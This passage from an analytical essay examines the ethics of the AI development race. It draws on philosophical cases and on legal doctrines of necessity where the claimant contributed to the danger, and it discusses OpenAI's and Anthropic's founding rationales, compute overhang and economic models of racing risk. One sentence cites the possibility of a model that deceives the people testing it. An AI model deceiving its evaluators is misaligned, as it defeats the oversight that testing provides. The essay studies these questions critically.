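- **The pickpocket.** Oliver lives among prosperous thieves and has come to believe that stealing is wrong. He would gladly change jobs if the police took theft seriously, and he even gives money to the Law and Order Party. But they don't, and his family would suffer if he stopped. He still has a duty to stop stealing.
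- **The pocketknife.** Kelly goes to a rough school where the principal ought to keep knives out but doesn't bother. She may have some duty to leave hers at home, but if the danger is serious enough, the need to protect herself may outweigh it.

Developers who say they would stop if everyone else did would like their situation to be like the cave case. It is only if stopping alone achieves nothing. If each new model adds to the danger whatever the others are doing, these developers are closer to Oliver, and their support for regulation doesn't excuse them. A developer that fears what a rival would do with a lead is more like Kelly. But Kelly doesn't make the other children's knives sharper, whereas a developer may push its rivals to build more powerful systems.

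A sincere wish to stop is therefore relevant, but it isn't enough. Kelly could ask the principal to search every bag at the door, including her own. If she opposed the search, or supported it only for other people's bags, we would stop believing she carried the knife reluctantly.

### When stopping seems to make no difference

A developer might grant all this and reply that someone else would take its place. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined that excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, and observed that a hired killer could use it too. His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

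Glover judges acts by their consequences, so he can't dismiss the excuse out of hand. A refusal that changes nothing does no good. But he thinks people are often wrong to believe that their refusal would change nothing. In one of his examples, a hundred armed bandits come to a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. By the next week they have scruples about harming people, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

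Glover concludes that when a harm builds up gradually, each contributor is responsible for a share of it, however small. Elections are different because they have a sharp threshold. If a candidate is going to win by thousands of votes, one more vote doesn't change who wins.

The danger from AI could fit either case. If each additional developer in the race leaves everyone a little less time for safety work, the developers are like the bandits. If all that matters is whether anybody builds a particular system, and somebody certainly will, then one developer's withdrawal would no more change the outcome than a missing vote in a landslide.

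But even a missing vote can have side effects. A scientist who publicly refuses to work on chemical weapons may change what colleagues think of such work. Glover admits that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, these effects may not be enough to make refusing the better choice. Someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have much more effect. Other people's reactions can also create what Glover calls a spiral. For example, when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer buy it.

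A leading AI developer is much closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist. If it stopped, its rivals would have less reason to hurry, and some might slow down too. They might also hire its staff and carry on, and nobody can say in advance where a spiral would begin. The claim that stopping would make no difference is therefore a forecast about how rivals would respond. It is least plausible when it comes from the company everyone else is watching, and like any forecast, it needs evidence.

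Some people would refuse the work whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said that a brave person takes no part in lies, even if lies come to rule the world. Glover worries that people who follow this principle keep their hands clean while others suffer for it. He says we can admire them without concluding that they did the right thing. Someone could also think a developer was right to stay in the race and still hold it responsible for helping to start it.

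### Predicting your own behaviour

The remaining dispute is about whether people may treat their own future conduct as a fixed fact when they decide what to do. Philosophers usually discuss it through the story of Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in a 1986 article. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung 2019) retells their version. The professor is asked to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and the book will get no review, which is the worst outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether he should accept, given that nothing prevents him from writing the review but he won't write it.

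The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the two main answers. Actualists say he should decline, because he would not write the review if he accepted. Possibilists say he should accept and write the review, because he could do both.

A developer considering a promise to pause could be in the same position. Making the promise and keeping it would be best, but making it and breaking it might be worst, because other people would have relied on it. If the developer expects to give in when its investors complain, an actualist would tell it not to promise, while a possibilist would tell it to promise and keep its word.

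Each answer has an uncomfortable consequence. If Procrastinate follows the possibilists' advice and says yes, he will bring about the worst result. Possibilists accept that a friend who knew this should tell him to decline, though some add that the friend's advice would be false. Actualists seem to let people escape their duties by having a bad character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualists have to say that he should kill someone today. A company that justified building a dangerous system by saying it would otherwise build a worse one would be reasoning in the same way.

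Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they didn't excuse Procrastinate. They held that he ought to decline if his only options are yes and no, and also that he ought to say yes and write the review. He can satisfy both requirements, though they sound incompatible, by accepting and writing. It would then be false that he wouldn't write, so he would have no duty to decline.

In *Prime Justice*, Estlund (2017) points out that this doesn't work in reverse. If Procrastinate declines, he still ought to have accepted and written the review. Estlund calls the duty to decline "concessive" because it takes his failure to write for granted. "Since we are going to race, we should race carefully" is concessive in the same way. It may well be true, since a careful race is better than a careless one. But if the developer ought not to be racing, that is still true after it announces that it will race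 anyway.

Other actualists are more lenient and count only the options a person can secure now. On that view, Procrastinate may have no duty to write a review if nothing he decides today would get him to write it. But a developer may be able to bind itself today, for example by signing a contract or giving an outside body the power to halt its work. If it can, then even on this view it can't use its own future weakness as an excuse.

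Cohen goes further and says that the rich "cannot treat their own choices as objective data". This seems too strict as a general rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who knows they would get drunk and ruin an ex-partner's wedding may be wise to stay at home. But that person uses the prediction as a reason to give something up, while the kidnapper uses a prediction about himself to get something from other people. A developer that asks for permission to hurry because "we will race anyway" does the same as the kidnapper. Its "we" includes both itself and its rivals. The developer may have to treat its rivals' racing as a fact, but it still decides whether to race itself.

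## The plea of necessity in law when the claimant helped cause the danger

In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and oil began to drift towards the English coast. When other attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Bombing a foreign ship would normally draw protests, but no other country objected. Britain cited the extreme danger and offered no legal argument. Lawyers now use the episode to explain the plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an international obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.

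Britain had not caused the tanker to run aground. If it had, a plea of necessity would have been much weaker, because international law denies the plea to a state that contributed to the emergency.

Lawyers have historical reasons to keep the plea narrow. In August 1914, the German chancellor defended the invasion of neutral Belgium by telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

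The leading judgment on the plea is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest and to share the cost and electricity equally. The larger power station, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would run mainly at peak demand, releasing water in surges. A second dam, at Nagymaros in Hungary, would even out the flow downstream.

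Work started in 1978. In 1983 Hungary asked to slow it down, mainly to save money, and in February 1989 the two countries agreed to speed it up again. The Gabčíkovo dam was 85 per cent complete that spring. In May, after intense criticism at home, the Hungarian government suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the dam there.

Hungary admitted that the treaty gave it no right to stop on its own, but pleaded "ecological necessity". It predicted that the project would lower the groundwater on its side of the border, leave the old river nearly dry and clogged with sand, and kill off the wildlife there. It also feared for the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

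The judges tested the plea against conditions drafted in 1980 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Hungary had to meet every condition, and it could not decide alone whether it had done so.

Hungary met the requirement of an essential interest, since the judges had "no difficulty" accepting that its concern for its natural environment qualified. In *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Judgment after a Quarter Century*, Harrington (2022) considers this an important step for environmental law because it meant that ecological harm could support a plea of necessity in a later case.

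Hungary failed to establish the peril. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported that nobody knew enough about the environmental risks and that it couldn't be certain the harm would happen. This may have justified more research, but the judges held that fear of a possible peril is not enough. A distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but most of the dangers Hungary cited were both distant and uncertain. The threat to Budapest's wells was more pressing, but much of it had already materialised before 1980, when people deepened the riverbed there to extract building materials.

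Hungary also had other ways to respond. It could have tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current carried off, or purified river water for Budapest. Purifying the water would have cost more, but the judges said the extra cost didn't determine whether a state of necessity existed. Further upstream, one of the main dams stood on Hungarian soil, so Hungary itself could have controlled part of the flow. The two governments were still negotiating, and might have agreed to change the project.

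The plea had therefore already failed. But the judges added that even a genuine state of necessity would not have helped Hungary, because Hungary "had helped, by act or omission to bring it about". They gave three main reasons. Hungary signed the treaty after both countries had carried out many scientific studies, so it presumably knew the risks as people then understood them. It treated the treaty as valid for years afterwards. And it asked for the work to go faster just before stopping it, although by its own account the science had advanced a great deal by then.

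This is a rather thin account of what counts as contributing. Everything on the list was lawful when Hungary did it. The judges also didn't compare Hungary's share of the blame with Czechoslovakia's. Hungary had argued that Czechoslovakia helped create the emergency by ignoring the ecological dangers and insisting that work continue, but the judges said they didn't need to decide whether this was true. So a state can lose the plea through its own contribution even if another state may also have contributed.

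Czechoslovakia also claimed that it had no choice and, like Hungary, pointed to the other country's conduct. It said that Hungary's withdrawal had forced it to finish a version of the project alone. In October 1992 it dammed the Danube on its own territory and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the Gabčíkovo canal. The Court held that this was unlawful too. As Harrington explains, the diversion was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

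Hungary had conceded that even a successful plea would not release it from its duty to compensate its partner. The plea would only have suspended Hungary's treaty obligations, which would have resumed as soon as the necessity passed.

### How much contribution is too much

The International Law Commission finished its rules on state responsibility in 2001. Article 25 of those rules, which replaced the 1980 draft, bars a plea of necessity if "the State has contributed to the situation of necessity". Read literally, this would bar the plea after even a tiny contribution, but the Commission's commentary requires the contribution to be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral".

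The Commission was more lenient about two related excuses. A state can plead force majeure when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply. It can plead distress when an official has no other reasonable way to save lives, such as when a captain shelters from a storm in foreign waters. A state loses these excuses only if the situation is "due" to its own conduct, alone or together with other causes. A state that contributed through an honest mistake, apparent only in hindsight, can still use them.

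The commentary explains that, for distress, saving lives should come first. The Commission treated necessity more strictly because it wanted to confine that plea more narrowly. This seems sensible, since a state pleading necessity had a real choice and decided to sacrifice someone else's rights.

Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 and 2002 showed how hard it is to define a substantial contribution. In the 1990s the government had sold its gas network to private investors and promised them tariffs calculated in dollars. In January 2002 it ended the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and converted the tariffs to pesos, which quickly lost most of their value. American investors claimed compensation under an investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

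Two of these claims went to tribunals at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). In the claim by CMS, which owned part of a gas pipeline company, ICSID's *Award* (2005) found that the crisis had both foreign and domestic causes. Because the tribunal thought the government's own policies had contributed substantially, it rejected the plea and ordered Argentina to pay $133.2 million. In the claim by LG&E, an energy company with shares in gas distributors, ICSID's *Decision on Liability* (2006) found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis. According to Reinisch (2006), in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration*, that tribunal accepted that a state of necessity existed for part of the time between 2001 and 2003 and relieved Argentina of responsibility for that period.

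The tribunals were judging the same crisis under the same treaty. They also shared an arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, who had been a judge in the Danube case.

Part of the explanation is that the LG&E tribunal expected the companies to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, and held that they had not proved it. *International Investment Law and the Host State's Power to Handle Economic Crises* argues that the tribunal got the burden of proof wrong on limits to the plea. There is a case for making the government prove that it did not contribute, since it knows most about its own policies and is asking for an exception. But no government could prove that its policies had no effect on its economy.

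A tribunal in a later Argentine case blamed the economic crisis on the government's budget deficit, its growing debt and its rigid labour market. These failings are fairly common, so if they rule out the plea of necessity, hardly any government will be able to use it in an economic crisis. But if they don't, foreign investors may have to pay for a government's mistakes.

The tribunals also disagreed about who should pay if the plea succeeded. The CMS tribunal said that Argentina would still owe compensation and its obligations would revive as the crisis eased. The LG&E tribunal left the losses from the emergency period with the investors. The International Law Commission did not say when compensation is due, but it explained that a state might have to pay because otherwise it could protect its own interests at the expense of an innocent state.

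### The careless camper and the police at the door

American criminal law contains a more gradual rule. In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a template for state legislatures. Section 3.02 gives people a defence if they break the law to prevent a greater harm. Under subsection 2, people who were reckless or negligent in bringing about the situation, or in judging what it required, lose this defence only against charges for which that degree of fault is enough to convict.

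Suppose a camper recklessly lets a campfire get out of control, then burns down a farmer's barn to make a firebreak and save a village. The camper would keep the necessity defence against a charge of arson that requires an intention to destroy the barn, but not against a charge of recklessly damaging property. If the camper had been merely negligent, the defence would be lost only against charges for which negligence is enough. In both cases burning the barn may have been the right thing to do, and the Code gives the camper no reason to let the village burn.

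The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky v. King* (2011) concerned an emergency that the police may have created. Officers in Lexington were chasing a man who had just sold crack cocaine. They heard a door close but didn't know which of two apartments he had entered. They smelled marijuana outside the left one, so they banged on its door as loudly as they could and shouted "Police". They heard people moving inside, thought someone was destroying evidence, and kicked the door in. The dealer was in the other apartment, but the officers found Hollis King with drugs, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

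American police normally need a warrant to search a home, but they may enter without one to stop people from destroying evidence. In a case where officers had knocked on a door before entering, the Kentucky Supreme Court held that they couldn't rely on this exception, because they should have foreseen that knocking would lead the people inside to destroy the drugs. The US Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one, holding that police lose the exception only if they create the urgency by violating the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, or by threatening to. Knocking on a door is lawful, so the officers didn't lose the exception by doing it.

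Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, thought a rule based on causation alone would leave very little of the exception. Drug dealers rarely destroy valuable drugs unless they are afraid of the police, so "in some sense the police always create the exigent circumstances", as a lower court had put it. He found foreseeability too vague. If a suspect might be in any of 20 apartments, it is unclear how likely it must be that the people behind one particular door will start flushing drugs. He also refused to make the result depend on whether the officers acted in bad faith, because courts generally judge a search by what the police did, not by their motives.

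Alito also stressed that the people inside could have ignored the knock, or opened the door and refused to let the officers in. If they tried to destroy evidence instead, they had "only themselves to blame". This argument goes beyond the point about lawful conduct, because it makes the occupants responsible for their reaction even when the police provoked it.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the urgency had to exist when the police arrived and could not result from their own conduct. Otherwise, she warned, officers with plenty of time to get a warrant could instead knock, listen and break the door down.

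The Supreme Court had only assumed that there was an emergency, and left the Kentucky court to decide whether there was one. The Congressional Research Service's *Warrantless, Police-Triggered Exigent Searches* (2011) suggested that courts worried about police creating emergencies might become stricter about what counts as one. The Kentucky court did much the same in King's own case in 2012. It held that the noises proved very little, since people who hear a knock may be getting up to answer the door, and it ruled the search unlawful.

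### When causing the danger is enough

The law's reasoning about people who cite an emergency they helped to create can carry over to AI companies. But the rules themselves were not written for AI companies, and none of them governs what the companies say about the race. The plea of necessity excuses breaking an obligation, and a company that builds a powerful model has usually not broken one.

These rules can limit the excuse without denying the danger, much as the kidnapper's premise stays true even though his argument fails Cohen's interpersonal test. In the campfire example, the village is in danger however the fire started. The International Court of Justice said expressly that it was not prejudging how grave Hungary's perils might be, and its finding that Hungary had contributed to the situation would have applied even if the dams had been about to ruin Budapest's water.

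The rules differ on whether causing the danger is enough to defeat the claim. Under Article 25, a substantial contribution rules out the plea, and the Danube judgment suggests that lawful acts can count. Under *Kentucky v. King*, only an actual or threatened violation of the Constitution matters. If the Danube judges had required an earlier wrong of that kind, Hungary's contribution would probably not have counted against it, since it had lawfully signed a treaty and agreed to a faster schedule. It would still have lost on the other conditions. The Model Penal Code falls somewhere in between, because its test is carelessness, and people can be careless without breaking any law until the harm occurs.

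Denying the plea to everyone who helped cause the danger can be too harsh. Someone who took every reasonable precaution may still have contributed to an emergency, and governments and police officers can hardly do their jobs without contributing to some. But if only an earlier breach of the law rules out the plea, the result depends on what the law forbade at the time. Where the law forbids very little, people can create one emergency after another and still use the plea. The Code's approach partly avoids both problems, but someone has to decide how much care was reasonable, which is hardest when the activity is new and there is no settled standard of care.

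A duty to compensate deals with part of the problem differently. The camper could burn the barn to save the village and then pay the farmer, and no court would first have to decide whether the camper's contribution to the fire was substantial. But this works only if the camper can afford to pay for the barn and the farmer is still there to be paid.

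## The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic to get ahead of less careful developers

OpenAI began with a version of the premise that AI development is a race. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He also suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

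Musk already distrusted Google and had tried to stop it from buying the AI lab DeepMind. In April 2026, he told a jury that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Fortune, 2026).

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made much of the early correspondence public. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) gives only Musk's side and accuses Altman of faking his concern about AI, but it quotes the emails. In June 2015, Altman proposed a lab that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December.

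Altman had asked whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. But the case for a new lab depended on whether Google would build AI as soon and as carelessly if nobody set up a rival. Someone could be certain that AI would arrive eventually and still doubt that a second well-funded lab would make its arrival safer.

### What OpenAI did to the pace

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He later told them that the work needed billions of dollars a year, according to emails that OpenAI released and Fortune (2024) reported. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than about $135 million from Musk and its other donors. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to bring in investors.

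The new lab also competed with Google for staff. It hired Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, away from Google. By Musk's account, Google responded with lavish pay offers to keep others from joining.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had language models but had not opened them to the public as a general chatbot, and it announced Bard about ten weeks later. The timing is good evidence that OpenAI hurried its rivals' products, but weaker evidence that it hurried the underlying research, much of which Google was doing anyway. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT uses, in 2017.

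OpenAI was also supposed to be more careful than Google. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint suggests that a founder's intentions are a poor guide to how a lab will behave under pressure, though it doesn't show that Google would have done better. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives this limited support, since players' unsafe choices depended much more on who was ahead than on their attitudes to risk.

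### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they did so because they thought that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade and that nobody knew how to train such a system to behave reliably. They might have preferred slower progress, but felt they had to prepare for what they expected.

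They also argued that safety researchers need the most capable models:

- Some of the worst problems, such as a model that deceives the people testing it, may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by following written principles.
- Researchers have to see how dangers and remedies change as models grow.
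- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with them can produce convincing evidence of it.

Buying access to somebody else's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need to retrain models and examine their inner workings. This argument is better than Altman's in one respect, because it gives a reason for building frontier models that would hold even if the company had no hope of winning the race.

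The essay concedes that safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. To limit this, Anthropic generally didn't publish work that made models more capable. It trained the first version of its main model, Claude, in spring 2022, and used it for research before offering it to the public. By March 2023 it was deploying Claude, saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

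That decision is some evidence that Anthropic showed restraint, and also that one company's restraint can achieve little, since OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic was holding back. But a rival can respond only to restraint it knows about and expects to last, and Anthropic's lasted about a year. By 2026 Anthropic was advertising Claude Opus 5 as "a step change improvement", which is hard to reconcile with following close behind the public frontier.

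Anthropic's founders had also helped produce the trend that worried them. In 2019 several of them worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. The same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2023 Anthropic guessed, based partly on spending trends, that the computing power used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years. Anthropic intended to train some of those models itself, so it was partly forecasting its own purchases.

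Matuschak, in *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, criticises Anthropic's essay for not discussing anyone's incentives or how Anthropic would affect other labs. The second criticism is slightly harsh, since Anthropic acknowledged that it might accelerate deployment. But it did not say how to tell whether that was happening, or at what point it would conclude that its presence was doing more harm than good.

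Musk founded a third such company, xAI, in 2023. According to his complaint, he made it a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because of the existential threat from AI. OpenAI was meant to counter Google, but within eight years of its founding, people who had left it had started two more competitors, Anthropic and xAI.

### The compute overhang

OpenAI had another argument for building early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that getting to human-level AI sooner would probably mean "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A compute overhang is computing power already available for developers to scale up a new system as soon as they learn how to build it.

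Suppose the first AI that can do a researcher's job needs a million chips, and the world's supply doubles every two years (both numbers are invented). If someone builds it when only a million chips exist, nobody can double its size for two years. If everyone waits ten years before learning how to build it, there will be 32 million chips, and its developer could make it 32 times as large almost immediately. People would then have much less time to notice and fix problems.

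The argument assumes that chips will pile up whether or not anyone builds advanced AI. Some would, because people buy fast chips for games and other uses. But AI developers are a large source of demand, and their orders pay for more factories. Lovely notes in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that the chipmaker Nvidia's value had risen more than 9,940 per cent since OpenAI's founding. Building AI early may use up today's spare chips while helping to create a much larger supply later.

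Lovely was writing in February 2024, just after the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was discussing a plan to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. GZERO Media's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* gives the venture's code name as Tigris. Lovely doubted that Altman would raise that much, but pointed out that the plan would increase the overhang Altman had warned about a year earlier.

OpenAI has continued to expand its supply of computing power. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reported that the company unveiled Jalapeño, the first chip of its own, in June 2026. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), listed ten other suppliers and partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD. Friar justified the strategy by cost, speed and energy efficiency, and argued that growth pays for research, infrastructure and safety,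 but didn't mention an overhang. In 2023, OpenAI had thought that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

Defenders of the chip plan have replied that chips aren't an overhang if developers use them straight away. They argue that the danger comes from idle chips that a new system could suddenly take over, and that steady expansion lets developers learn from each step. They add that many AI chips suit only certain kinds of model, so a very different system might not run on them. Jalapeño, for example, is for running finished models, and OpenAI doesn't present it as a training chip.

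This reply is partly right, but a developer that found a much better method could move chips from serving customers to running thousands of AI researchers. More chips therefore allow a larger jump, unless something else limits the developer. The reply also weakens the original reason for hurrying, because an overhang is less dangerous if the world can safely absorb a rapid expansion of computing power.

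*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much a lab can delay AI progress while chips accumulate. It assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. In the model, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that halves the share of its computing power going to capability research takes 22.1 months. The growing supply of chips cancels much of the delay because the lab has more of them to work with by the later stages.

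In Gan's main case, slowing down still lowers the risk because safety researchers keep learning in the extra months. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems. The model therefore shows that the value of waiting depends heavily on what people do with the time. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because Altman worried about sudden gains in capability, and in the model these are no more dangerous than gradual gains of the same size.

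### How an extra competitor changes the risk

*Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known early model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each developer has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its ability minus its safety. The developer with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a developer minds a rival winning. At the maximum enmity of 1, a developer considers losing as bad as a disaster.

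Suppose the developers know one another's abilities and enmity is at its maximum. A developer in second place will cut its safety almost to nothing if that lets it win. The leader can therefore afford only as much safety as its lead. If the two developers have abilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Here is what happens if a third developer joins them:

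| Entrant's ability | Winner's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

An entrant far behind the leader changes nothing, while one far ahead makes the race safer. An entrant close to the leader does the most harm because it removes the margin the leader was using for safety. If enmity were 0.5, the original leader could maintain twice as much safety, and the risk without an entrant would be only 20 per cent.

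In the model, staying at the frontier without pushing it forward is the most dangerous position, which is awkward for a company that aims to do this. However, all developers in the model care equally about avoiding a disaster, so it can't show what an unusually careful entrant would add.

The 2016 paper also found that races become more dangerous when developers know one another's abilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later found that this effect depends on the gap between them. Developers may cut corners if they learn that they are close, but may relax if they learn that they are far apart.

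*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety lowers the risk that the winner's system causes a catastrophe. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

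Once more than a certain number of firms are racing, they keep going even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that someone else causes, so it "may as well participate", as Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). This helps explain how executives can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also means their spending isn't evidence that they think the race is worthwhile.

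More resources for each firm always bring the technology sooner. When there are only a few firms, more resources can also make it safer, because each firm can afford both speed and safety. OpenAI and Anthropic attracted a great deal of new investment, so the result about dividing fixed resources doesn't describe their entry very well and probably understates how much they sped up development.

Polborn, one of the study's three economists, had reached a different result a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) considers players whose risky activity might cross an unknown threshold and destroy them all. In this model, the danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. So economists don't agree that every extra competitor raises the risk. The step from one serious competitor to two may matter most, which would make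 OpenAI's founding more important than Anthropic's. But Google was not entirely alone in 2015, as Musk's reference to Facebook's spending shows.

All the players in Polborn's model end up equally reckless, even if they value winning differently. The most reckless player determines what level of recklessness they can settle on. A careful entrant would then have to behave like the others to stay in the race.

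Gan finds that labs race harder as their number grows, if the total danger at a given speed stays the same. Gan assumes that three racing labs take 18 months and have a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A common rule on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent, though the size of the difference depends on the assumed figures.

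### When a careful entrant lowers the risk

The argument for founding a careful company holds only if its extra care lowers the risk of disaster by more than the extra speed raises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 20 per cent if the company stays out. If it enters, everyone goes faster, and the risk is 24 per cent if a careless firm wins and 12 per cent if the careful company wins.

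If the entrant's chance of winning is *p*, the total risk is 24 − 12*p* per cent. Entering therefore lowers the risk from 20 per cent only if *p* is more than one third. For example, the risk rises to 21 per cent if *p* is one quarter and falls to 18 per cent if *p* is one half.

The threshold is the harm from the faster race (24 − 20) divided by the benefit of having the entrant win instead of a careless firm (24 − 12). It changes a great deal when one of the numbers changes:

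| Change to the example | Entrant must win more often than |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 3 |
| Competition raises the entrant's own risk to 18% | 2 times in 3 |
| The entrant's safety research lowers the careless firm's risk to 21% | 1 time in 9 |
| Someone else would have entered anyway, so the risk without this company is 23% | 1 time in 12 |

The chance of winning is the easiest of these numbers to estimate. Investors and forecasters can compare the companies' models, chips and staff, though they may disagree about what counts as winning. People can also compare how careful the companies are by testing their current models and checking whether each company keeps its promises. These comparisons might show that one company is safer than another, but nobody can use them to produce a reliable estimate, such as 12 or 24 per cent, for systems that don't exist yet.

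The 20 per cent is even harder to estimate, because it describes a world in which the company never entered the race. Historians can date releases and count spending, but they can't observe the same decade without OpenAI. The calculation depends entirely on the gap between 20 and 24, which is smaller than anyone's margin of error for either number, so a founder who wants to start a company can easily choose figures that justify it without being dishonest.

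The other rows of the table contain the best defences of OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety research can help even if the company that does it never wins the race. Anthropic publishes much of its research on how models work internally and how to train them to behave, and its rivals can use it. If that research brought the careless firm's risk below 20 per cent, a careful firm would lower the total risk by entering, even with no chance of winning.

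Some of that research also makes models more commercially useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones. Anthropic acknowledges a debate about whether this "really" was safety research, but maintains that it was. It can be safety research and still speed up the race by making models easier to sell. Better safety research also may not stop firms from racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms can remain in a stable race even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

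A company at the frontier can also influence its rivals. In the Chicago study, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly gives its competitors a reason to slow down. An outsider can't make that commitment because it has no development of its own to slow. Anthropic tried to make such a commitment with its scaling policy, which tied development to safety standards. In Gan's model, however, rivals slow only part of the way when one lab holds back, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

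OpenAI's charter has a clause about helping, rather than racing, another organisation that is in the late stages of development. Such promises are hard to assess before anyone has to keep them. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, which discusses OpenAI's 2023 post, describes a hypothetical ExxonMobil that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

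Governments also listen to leading companies. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* commits the company to advocating a way for policymakers to manage AI risks across the industry. A more careful company may persuade legislators that strict rules are practical, since it already follows some of them. But it can also use its access to weaken rules. Musk's complaint accuses OpenAI of doing this when it opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047.

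Much of the race might have happened anyway. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily in 2015, and other researchers would probably have discovered before long that larger models work better. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic caused less extra risk than they would have otherwise. This defence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because a race was plainly under way by 2021. But OpenAI had done a good deal to start that race while some of Anthropic's founders worked there.

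## The claim that the United States cannot slow down because China will not

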